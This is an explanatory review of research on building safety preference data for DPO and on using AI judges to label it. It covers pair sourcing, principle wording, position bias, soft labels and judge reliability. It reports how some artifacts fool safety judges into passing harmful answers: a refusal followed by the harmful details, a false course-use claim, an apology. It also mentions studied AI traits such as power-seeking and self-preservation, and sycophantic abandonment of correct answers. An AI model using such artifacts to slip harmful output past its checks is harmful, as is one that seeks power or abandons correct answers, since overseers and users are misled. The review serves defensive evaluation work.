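They did check general ability, on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and the averages barely changed. For Llama 3.1 they ranged from 56% to 58% across all the methods. But the team tested separate models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so these scores don't show whether the safety-trained models stayed capable. Some individual scores also changed much more than the averages. One Mistral model scored ten points lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and eleven points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when trained on GPT-4o pairs instead of the original UltraFeedback pairs.

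Some of the gap between self-generated pairs and GPT-4o pairs may come from the labels. In the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o's answer was always the chosen one, even if the policy's own answer was safer. The comparison with the 11-model pool is cleaner, because a reward model ranked the responses in both cases and only the models that wrote them differed. The averages in that comparison are 14% and 22%, a much smaller difference.

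Pairing responses carelessly can make the trained model much less safe. Training on the human-preferred responses and the dataset's own rejected responses gave an average attack success rate of 26%. When Wang and colleagues kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with the policy's, the rate rose to 57%. The human labels were only relative, so a chosen response could still be harmful. Because the policy had already had safety fine-tuning, the rejected response was probably the safer one in some of the new pairs.

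### Learning the writer instead of the lesson

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut. DPO pushes the policy towards whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the policy wrote every rejected one, the policy can reduce its loss by moving towards GPT-4o's style without learning which requests are dangerous.

Their training curves fit this explanation. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps on GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly and stayed fairly high on self-generated pairs. They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's text from the policy's almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped much more on self-generated pairs.

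Wang and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss against attack success for all the trained models. The safest models had been trained on moderately separable pairs, while pairs that were very easy or very hard to separate gave poor results. They suggest that in the hard cases the two responses may hardly differ in safety, or the labels may contradict each other. The link between separability and safety is a correlation, and the datasets also differ in how their labels were decided, so it can't establish that separability itself causes the poor results.

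Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how much a fixed pair of writers gives away. Take any surface feature, such as bold headings. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses it in a share p_c of them, and the model that writes the rejected ones uses it in a share p_r. A classifier that looks only at this feature can then identify the chosen response with accuracy

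½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, even if headings have nothing to do with quality. Collecting more prompts doesn't reduce this accuracy. With a pool of models, the gap between the shares varies from pair to pair and can partly cancel out. When the policy writes both responses under the same settings, the shares start out equal, and a gap appears only if the labeller tends to favour the feature. The formula therefore predicts roughly the order that Wang and colleagues found, with self-generated pairs best, pools next and fixed pairings worst.

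DPO can also exaggerate a surface difference far beyond anything in the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three bold sections over responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 sections per response to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. Training the model to imitate the three-section responses instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

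Wang and colleagues tried to find the feature responsible in their own data. They ran three controls on the pairs that combined human-preferred responses with the policy's own, where attack success started at 51%:

- **Length.** Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%.
- **Format.** Removing list symbols, speaker labels and other stray markers gave 60%.
- **Relevance.** Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 rated both responses equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

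None of these controls solved the problem, and with 100 test requests none of the changes is clearly different from zero. The policy may have used some other feature, or it may have used several at once, which the team could not rule out because it applied each control separately. The labels may also have been wrong, since none of the controls tested whether the chosen response was the safer one.

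*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) complicates this explanation. It argues that when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO approximates ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If so, training on GPT-4o's answers should teach the policy to refuse when GPT-4o does. But Wang and colleagues took their rejected responses from the policy before training, so the approximation may not hold in their experiment. It would help to know how many of GPT-4o's answers were refusals, but they don't report this.

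### From a reward model to an AI judge

Wang and colleagues ranked the self-generated responses with a reward model, which they don't name, rather than with a prompted judge given written principles. Their experiment is therefore evidence about where the responses should come from, but it doesn't show whether such a judge would rank them well enough to get the same benefit.

Self-generated pairs are probably harder to judge than pairs from a pool of strong and weak models, because two samples from one policy are often similar. If a judge guesses on close pairs, it adds contradictory labels, which Wang and colleagues suspect are why some of their datasets are the hardest to separate. A judge that is accurate on pairs from different models may still be too inaccurate on pairs from one model.

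Finding the best and worst of eight responses takes eight scores from a reward model. A judge comparing every pair would need 28 comparisons, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders. Developers can avoid making this many comparisons by asking the judge to score each response individually or by sampling only two responses.

Constitutional AI is the closest precedent for using a prompted judge to label pairs of responses generated by the model being trained, but it used reinforcement learning. Its policy generated new responses throughout training. With DPO, a fixed set of pairs gradually stops resembling the policy's output, so some developers collect fresh samples for each round.

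### Deliberately pairing strong and weak models

Other researchers have had good results with the arrangement that failed in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Geng and colleagues proposed delta learning, in which the larger of two models from the same family writes every chosen response and the smaller one writes every rejected response. They claim that the policy can learn from the difference in quality, the delta, even if both responses are worse than its own. Ai2 used this method for its rule-labelled Olmo 3 pairs.

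Geng and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2's Tülu 3 project. Its original preference data consisted of responses from strong models, with GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000. Replacing these with pairs of responses from Qwen models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters raised the trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When GPT-4o relabelled the new pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave about the same result.

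The benefit depends on how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. In tests with 21 combinations of Qwen models, performance improved until this gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Ai2's first attempt at building the data for *Olmo 3* used GPT-4.1 to judge responses from mostly strong models. It brought no improvement over Ai2's older data, probably because the chosen and rejected responses were too similar. Including weak models for every prompt and rejecting the worst response raised the benchmark average from 55.4 to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4.

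Curci and colleagues argue that fixed pairs are not as good as judged ones, even for general ability. They started with an Ai2 dataset in which many models had written the responses and a judge had labelled them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from fixed pairs of models. Training on the original data raised a small Ai2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1. The chosen response was the longer one about 82% of the time in the Qwen pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. Ai2 had limited this bias towards longer responses in *Olmo 3* by capping the difference in length at 100 tokens for chat prompts.

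Benchmark gains are also a poor guide to whether the labels are right. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on pairs of mathematics answers and deliberately varied which answers were correct. Accuracy rose slightly from 71.1% even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. A safety label that favours the dangerous answer would probably do more harm.

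### Whether the results conflict

The results of Wang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues are compatible on general ability. Wang and colleagues also found that a stronger model's answers worked about as well as self-generated ones on general benchmarks. They did find a difference in safety, which Geng and colleagues tested separately.

| Model | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Average |
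|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Original GPT-4o-judged data | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

The pair of models that gave the best general scores also made the policy easiest to jailbreak, meaning that users could more often get around its refusals with a specially written prompt. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because the chosen responses came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller model in the pair. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pair also lowered resistance by eight points, even though the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one. The judged data lowered resistance too, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared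 by all the datasets contributed.

Fixed pairs don't always reduce safety. The safety scores of the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 rose slightly during DPO on such pairs alone, by 1.9 points for the smaller version and 0.5 for the larger, from a low starting point of about 65. About 6% of the prompts were safety prompts. Such pairs can also pass on other traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that they accounted for most of the rise in how often Olmo 3 Instruct abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

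Preferring the larger model's response is a reasonable labelling rule for mathematics, where larger models are usually better, but it isn't reliable for safety. For safety prompts, the evidence favours sampling several responses from the policy and having a judge pick the safest, provided the developer has measured the judge's accuracy on responses as similar to each other as these. Delta-learning pairs are easier to justify for general skills than for safety, and a developer who uses them should test jailbreak resistance before and after training.

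## Instructing the judge and turning its verdicts into labels

Once a developer has prompts and responses, labelling them takes six steps:

1. Write the principles, keeping rules about harm apart from rules about helpfulness.
2. Decide whether the judge will compare two responses or score one at a time.
3. Decide whether it will reason in writing before it answers.
4. For comparisons, run every pair twice, with the responses in opposite order.
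5. Average the probabilities from the two runs before picking a winner.
6. Keep the pair with a hard label, keep it with a soft label, or drop it.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a judge needs a separate rule for each kind of problem. They chose five traits that a chat model might express: a desire for power, for survival or for copying itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on its own identity. They wrote four principles against each trait, and a 175-billion-parameter judge compared pairs of responses under one of the four, drawn at random. The judge then relabelled the same pairs under a general rule, to prefer whatever is best for humanity. This rule had nine wordings, also drawn at random, including one in which the judge had to say which response someone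 "who deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

The team trained a reward model on each set of labels, so the models differed only in the principles behind their labels. On some traits the general rule worked almost as well as the specific ones. It was weakest on insistence on identity, where its reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. On ordinary harm, tested with 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had agreed, the general rule did better than the specific rules, which were written against five narrow traits.

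For the five traits, the general rule worked only when the reward model also had 175 billion parameters. Smaller reward models learned much less from the same labels. A small policy trained with DPO might also learn less from them, but Kundu and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

A vague principle also hides decisions about what it means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to detect before deployment. With a specific rule, a developer can at least check the labels against its text.

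The wording of a principle also affects how often the judge agrees with people. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote 185 principles in the form "Choose the response that…" and had Llama 3 8B apply each one to 1,800 conversations in which people had already picked a response. On average, the judge matched the human choice only 57.8% of the time. Positive wording, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable", raised the odds of a match by 27%, enough to take a principle's match rate from 55% to about 61%. Principles about what a response does did slightly better than those about the assistant's character.

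One of the lowest scores, 51.3%, belonged to a principle about caution with medical advice. The principle may still be a good one, since most of the conversations probably had nothing to do with medicine, and it gives no reason to prefer either of two replies about holiday plans. Drawing principles at random, as in Constitutional AI, also pairs prompts with principles that don't apply to them, which probably contributed to the poor label in Zhang's bank-robbery example. Developers can avoid this by sorting prompts by subject and using only the relevant principles.

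Long lists also contain a lot of duplication. Kyrychenko and colleagues identified principles that tended to select the same responses, and used this to cut Anthropic's 58 principles to 15. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on labels from each list, using a DPO-like method that needs no reference model.

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
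| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Over-refusal (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The shorter list did about as well or better on every test. Positive wording had brought the judge closer to human choices, but the trained models followed negatively worded rules best, including the one about medical caution. So a developer needs to check both the judge's labels and what the trained model learned from them.

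### Separating harm from helpfulness

If the instruction is simply to choose the better response, the judge has to trade harm against helpfulness in a way that nobody has written down. One solution is to fix the order, so that helpfulness counts only between responses that are equally safe. For a borderline medical question, the judge's prompt might read:

> A user asks: "How much paracetamol is too much in one day?" Nothing else in the conversation suggests a risk of self-harm.
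>
> Check for harm first. A response is harmful if it helps someone take an overdose or describes an unsafe dose as safe. Stating the daily limit printed on the packet is not harmful.
>
> If only one response is harmful, choose the other. If neither is harmful, choose the one that answers more accurately and explains when to get urgent help. Prefer a safe answer to a refusal.
>
> Response A: [text]
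>
> Response B: [text]
>
> Answer with A or B only.

The remark about the rest of the conversation is included because the same question needs different criteria if the user has just mentioned wanting to die. The judge also needs the correct limit, and the developer can add the figure to the prompt if there is any doubt that the judge has it.

This prompt doesn't let the judge report that both responses are harmful. A separate check of each response can catch those pairs, and the developer can then drop them or replace one response with a safe answer.

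### Comparing, scoring and reasoning

Style influences AI judges more when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models choose between pairs of general chat responses. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more confident, more long-winded or more flattering, and repeated the test. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of comparisons. When they scored each response separately, the ranking flipped only about 9% of the time.

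The team also tested pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, so neither deserved to win. Judges who scored each response separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, while judges who compared the two directly declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. But scoring may be stable partly because the scores are coarse. If most pairs get the same score out of seven, a change in style won't reverse the ranking, but a small difference in safety may not show up either.

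However, *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which comparisons were more stable than scores and closer to human judgement. Which method works better may depend on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known winners. The table gives the judges' accuracy on the safety pairs, where guessing would score 50%. All its figures are based on the judge's probabilities rather than only its top answer.

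| Judge | Scoring, with reasoning | Scoring, no reasoning | Comparing, with reasoning | Comparing, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 80.8% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 65.7% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 55.5% |

The method made little difference for GPT-4o. All three small judges did best when scoring single responses, and reasoning either lowered their scoring accuracy or left it about the same. They needed reasoning when comparing responses. Based on all their tests, the researchers recommend comparisons without reasoning for large judges and scores without reasoning for small ones.

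Reasoning can make the judge's probabilities too extreme, which is why Anthropic limited how extreme such labels could be in Constitutional AI. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the average standard deviation of the verdict was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

This advice may not hold for newer judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt for each method, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) concluded that reasoning improves judging. A developer who wants both reasoning and soft labels can run the judge several times and count the verdicts. If it picks X in seven runs out of ten, the label is 70% for X. This also works for a commercial judge whose provider doesn't reveal probabilities, but it takes ten queries instead of one.

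### Running both orders

Suppose response X to the paracetamol question gives the daily limit and explains when to call a doctor, while response Y only tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The judge gives X a probability of 0.85 when X comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The label depends on what the developer does with these numbers:

| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Query once, with X first | X, at 85% |
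| Query once, with X second | Y, at 65% |
| Average the two orders | X, at 60% |
| Count a disagreement as a tie | 50% each |
| Keep only pairs on which both orders agree | None: the pair is dropped |

If the developer queries the judge only once, the label is fairly confident, but which response it favours depends on which came first. In this example, coming first adds 25 percentage points, since 0.85 is 0.60 + 0.25 and 0.35 is 0.60 − 0.25. Averaging the two orders cancels that bonus as long as it is the same size in both.

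Accuracy also depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the judge's answer becomes a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama 3.1 8B reason before each comparison. Taking a verdict from each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities before picking a winner gave 73.1%. The two methods can differ only on pairs where the orders disagree, so the whole gain came from pairs that an agree-only rule would have discarded.

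A hard label still overstates the certainty of a winner picked this way. Picking a winner raised the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because mistakes then counted as fully confident. Keeping the averaged probability as the prediction reduced the error to 0.222, with about the same accuracy.

### Contradictory scores and circular preferences

Even when a judge sees each pair in both orders, its verdicts can contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of inconsistency. In the first, the judge's scores contradict its comparisons. It may give response X four points and response Y three, but prefer Y or declare a tie when it sees them together, or it may score them equally but prefer one in the comparison. In the second, the comparisons contradict each other. The judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or it may call X and Y equal, and Y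 and Z equal, but not X and Z.

If a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce its verdicts. If a dataset contains all three pairs with hard labels, the best fit gives the responses equal scores, so the labels cancel out and the model learns nothing from them. This problem arises when a developer samples several responses to a prompt and compares them all in pairs. It can't arise in a dataset that has only one pair per prompt or ranks responses by their scores.

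*TrustJudge* proposes a remedy for each inconsistency. For scores, the judge uses a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point one, and software averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. Averaging helps even on the 5-point scale. A judge that gives a probability of 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4 would normally report 3, and so would a judge that gives 99% to 3 and 1% to 4. Their weighted averages are 3.38 and 3.01.

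For comparisons, software adds the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss across both orders of the pair and picks the outcome with the largest total. An alternative is to accept the verdict from whichever order the judge assigns a higher probability as text. Adding the probabilities usually left fewer contradictions.

The tests used general chat questions, with responses from strong and weak models. In the table, "Circular" is the share of five-response sets that contain at least one circle or one contradiction about ties.

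| Judge | Scores contradict comparisons, before → after | Circular, before → after | Correct comparisons, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Circular preferences fell sharply, but the baseline somewhat exaggerates the improvement. It counts every disagreement between the two orders as a tie, and most of the contradictions involved ties, so much of the improvement comes from no longer turning disagreements into ties. Accuracy rose by only one to three points for the two larger judges, so a judge can become far more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

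Two further tests in *TrustJudge* matter for safety labelling. When judges evaluated factuality, coherence and helpfulness in separate prompts, their scores still contradicted their comparisons 46% to 52% of the time, or 38% to 44% with the remedy. Judging harm and helpfulness separately therefore makes the criteria clearer but doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. In the second test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training in reasoning contradicted itself about twice as often as the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge.

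They also trained two policies with DPO on responses from various models to 5,000 questions. One policy's labels came from ordinary 5-point scores and the other's from weighted 100-point scores. GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers with a standard model's on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Before DPO | 5-point labels | 100-point labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 8.0% | 20.9% | 24.2% |
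| The same, adjusted for length | 11.2% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, win rate | 8.1% | 15.1% | 18.8% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 11.9% | 16.8% | 18.5% |

In the text of the paper, the new labels' gain for Llama over the 5-point baseline is given as 16.2 points, but that is the gain over the model before DPO. The finer scores alone added 3.2 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen, and less than half as much when the test adjusted for length. Some of the benefit may therefore be a preference for longer answers. The experiment used neither safety prompts nor the remedy for circular preferences.

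Another option is to train the judge. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first taught a model to follow written criteria, then used DPO to make it ignore order, length and format, and finally rewarded it when its scores matched its comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels on 76.8% of a general test set, up from 69.6% before this training.

### Why soft labels restrain training

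An averaged label of 60% has a very different effect on training from a hard label. Let Δ be the gap between the scores of X and Y, and let p be the label's probability for X. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

loss = −p × ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − σ(Δ))

The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the label, at

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

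The best gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 for a 60% label and 1.73 for an 85% label. If training pushes the gap past the best value, the slope of the loss changes sign and the next update pulls the gap back. Anthropic capped labels at 60% in Constitutional AI, so no single label had a best gap above 0.405.

A hard label sets p to 1, so the slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap Δ. The loss falls from 0.51 at a gap of 0.405 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.002 at 6, but it never reaches zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss a little by widening the gap, even if the judge reversed its verdict when the responses were shown in the other order.

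DPO uses the same loss, but calculates the gap from the policy's own probabilities. The gap is τ times the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of X's probability to Y's has grown since training began. With τ at 0.1, a gap of 0.405 means that the ratio is about 58 times what it was under the reference model. A doubtful label can still change the policy, but only by a limited amount.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a disadvantage of this restraint. If the label is 55% but the policy's current gap already implies 80% for X, cross-entropy will pull the two responses back towards equality, which achieves nothing useful when both are good answers. The paper instead multiplies the gap by 2p − 1 before applying the hard-label loss. The factor is 0.9 for a 95% label, 0.2 for a 60% label and 0 for a tie, so near-ties have little influence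 on training.

In tests that included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this method beat hard labels, especially when most of the labels had only moderate confidence. But it no longer gives the gap a finite best value, so training on a 60% label is slow but doesn't stop. Ordinary cross-entropy may therefore be the more cautious choice when a wrong safety label could do serious damage.

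*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives doubtful pairs less weight instead of dropping them, but it bases the weight on how reliable the two answers seem, not on the judge's confidence. This method scored 0.5 to 1.6 points out of 100 higher than plain DPO on summaries and question answering. The paper didn't test it on safety.

### What an agree-only rule removes

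Dropping every pair on which the two orders disagree is simpler, and it works with a judge that gives only a verdict. Qian used this rule in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (November 2026) to make a small Chinese model's essays less formulaic. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared each of 382 pairs twice, in separate runs with the order reversed, and gave the same verdict both times on 307. Qian set aside 67 of those for testing and trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model directly on the other 240 with DPO.

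After a first run on 89 pairs, the judge preferred the trained model's essays in 83% of 24 blind comparisons on new prompts, with ties counted as half a win. A longer run on all 240 training pairs reduced the median essay to 75 characters, although the prompts had asked for about 300. The chosen response was the shorter one in 68% of the pairs that had passed the filter.

Checking that a judge gives the same verdict in both orders doesn't remove biases unrelated to order. A judge that favours short answers will choose the short one whether it comes first or second. The study was about style, not safety, but a judge that favours refusals or stock warnings would pass the same check, and the filter would keep its labels as if they were reliable.

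The rule mostly removes close pairs. In the paracetamol example, being first added 25 percentage points. If the bonus were the same for every pair, the verdicts in the two orders would agree only when the average was above 75% or below 25%. The rule therefore acts as a confidence filter whose threshold depends on the judge's position bias rather than on a choice by the developer. With a more biased judge, the rule would discard more of the data.

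This removes many of the examples that matter most for safety. A pair that sets a plain refusal against bomb-making instructions will stay in the dataset, but one that sets a careful partial answer against a refusal, as with the paracetamol question, often won't. The policy then trains mainly on obvious cases and gets little guidance on where to stop refusing. This may affect self-generated pairs most, because their two responses are so similar.

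Keeping every disputed pair would be a mistake, since some are close to coin tosses. Qian didn't train on the 75 rejected pairs, so it's unclear whether they would have helped or hurt. A cautious developer could keep disputed pairs with their averaged soft labels and send those on medicine, self-harm and other borderline subjects to qualified people. The developer should also count the rejected pairs in each subject, because a filter that removes 20% of the whole dataset might remove 5% of the bomb-making prompts and 60% of the medical ones.

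## Measuring how accurate and consistent the judge is

Averaging the two orders removes one known bias, but the resulting labels can still be wrong. Before training on them, a developer needs four separate checks:

1. Agreement with people: how often the judge's label matches the one that qualified people chose.
2. Stability: how often the verdict changes when the judge sees the same input again, or the same content in other words.
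3. Agreement between judges: how often different judges choose the same label.
4. Resistance to artifacts: how often the verdict changes when someone adds a surface feature, such as an opening apology, that leaves the harmful content in place.

A judge can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

### Two tests for artifacts

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) compared 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 on 2,303 pairs of responses that trained annotators had labelled for safety. Half the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest concerned sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation or self-harm. The judges could choose either response or a tie.

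In the first test, the researchers paired each response with a copy of itself that had an artifact added. The two are equally safe, so the right verdict is a tie. For the apology artifact, the copy opened by saying sorry and declining to respond, then continued with the whole original text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the copy minus the share in which it preferred the original. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apology by up to 98%, and eight other judges favoured it by 39% or more. A score near zero doesn't always mean that the judge called ties correctly, because a judge that picks the copy half the time and the original half the time also scores zero.

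The second test is closer to ordinary use. The researchers took pairs written by two different models, added an artifact to every response from one of them, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. An apology changed it by up to 15 points. Changing which model's responses came first changed it by up to about 30 points, with some judges favouring the first response and others the second. Judging each pair in both orders helps only with this position effect. A fake citation lowered the win rate by up to eight points. Longer wording and a closing offer of further help had little effect.

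The table shows six of the judges. The last two columns are in percentage points, and the position column ignores direction.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Verdicts changed on a rerun | Net preference for an apology | Win-rate change from position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 4.2% | 66 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 0.1% | 46 | 16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 5.7% | 97 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 0.9% | 67 | 29 |
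| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 0.0% | 40 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | 0.7% | −2 | 13 |

Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often, but an apology strongly swayed its verdicts. An apology barely affected Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement with people. Mixtral gave the same verdicts every time, but some of them were wrong.

In most model families, the larger judge agreed with people more often, but larger judges were not reliably more robust. An apology changed the win rate by 6 points with Llama 3 70B and 12 points with the 8B model. Position changed it by 18 points with the 70B model and 4 points with the 8B model.

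Agreement also varied by type of harm. The best judge matched people on 78% of the pairs about child sexual abuse material, but no single judge got above 59% on self-harm, for which there were only 108 pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. When two responses were equally safe, the researchers encouraged annotators to pick the one of higher quality, but told the judges to call it a tie. Annotators also had a detailed definition of safety, whereas the judges got only a short instruction and two examples, so a judge with proper written principles might do better.

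### What newer judges show

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that artifacts barely affect some newer judges but do affect others. They took 600 responses, half harmful and half refusals, and added one of nine artifacts, each a fixed text, before or after each response without changing the response itself. Eight automatic judges labelled each response individually as safe or unsafe. The researchers counted how often a correct verdict became wrong after the addition. For comparison, they measured a noise floor, the share of unmodified responses on which a judge's verdict varied across three runs.

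The table shows how often three of the added texts turned a correct "unsafe" into "safe".

| Judge | Refusal, then the harmful answer | Claim that it is for a university course | Reflection on ethics | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
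| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The first two rows show the same model with different prompts. The judge missed a fifth of the responses that began by refusing and then supplied the details, even though the general instructions said to treat such responses as unsafe. The content-only instructions were shorter and told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing. A judge may not act on a warning in its prompt, so developers should test the exact wording they plan to use.

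Neither reruns nor a second judge would have revealed these failures. Llama Guard 4, a content moderation model, almost always gave the same verdict when rerun, yet 11.9% of the harmful responses with the university claim fooled it on all three runs. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 94.2% of the unmodified responses, the highest of any pair of judges, but a refusal fooled one of them about 50 times as often as the other.

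GPT-4o mini's mistakes also clustered by subject. The added refusal caused it to misjudge 46% of disinformation responses but none of the 17 about malware. The chat models in the study were small or mid-sized, and all the judges scored single responses, so the size of the effect on preference pairs from a top model is still unknown.

Newer judges are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that Claude called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rates from three prompts that differed only in phrasing could be 20 points apart. Most of the instability came from copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with less than six for every other type of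 harm. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was the most accurate.

A judge's verdicts should change when the rule it applies changes. Testing whether they stay the same when the instructions are reworded doesn't check this, because a judge that ignored its instructions would pass. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of multilingual prompts, the altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. With the original definition, the judges were about as accurate as with no definition.

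The judges did understand the altered rules. They followed them more than twice as well when the researchers asked them to sort the same prompts into classes 1 and 2, without mentioning safety. Accuracy against human labels didn't predict which judges would follow a new definition. So a judge can score well on a public benchmark, whose definition of safety resembles the one the judge learned in training, and still apply that learned definition when a developer's constitution defines safety differently.

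### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two judges label the same responses, and each labels 98% of them safe. If their labels were independent, both would on average label 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the responses safe and 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% unsafe, so they would agree on about 96% by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each flag 20 of 1,000 responses as unsafe but only five of those responses are the same, they agree on 97% of all responses. The agreement expected by chance is 96.08%, so kappa is only (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.23. Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If the judges shared ten flags instead of five, raw agreement would rise only to 98%, but kappa would roughly double to 0.49. It's best to report raw agreement, kappa and the number of shared flags together.

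Preference pairs have less of this problem. If the responses appear in random order, each judge should pick the first one about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so a judge that matches people on 71% of pairs has a kappa of 0.42. Correcting for chance matters most when judges label single responses, for instance to find pairs in which both responses are harmful.

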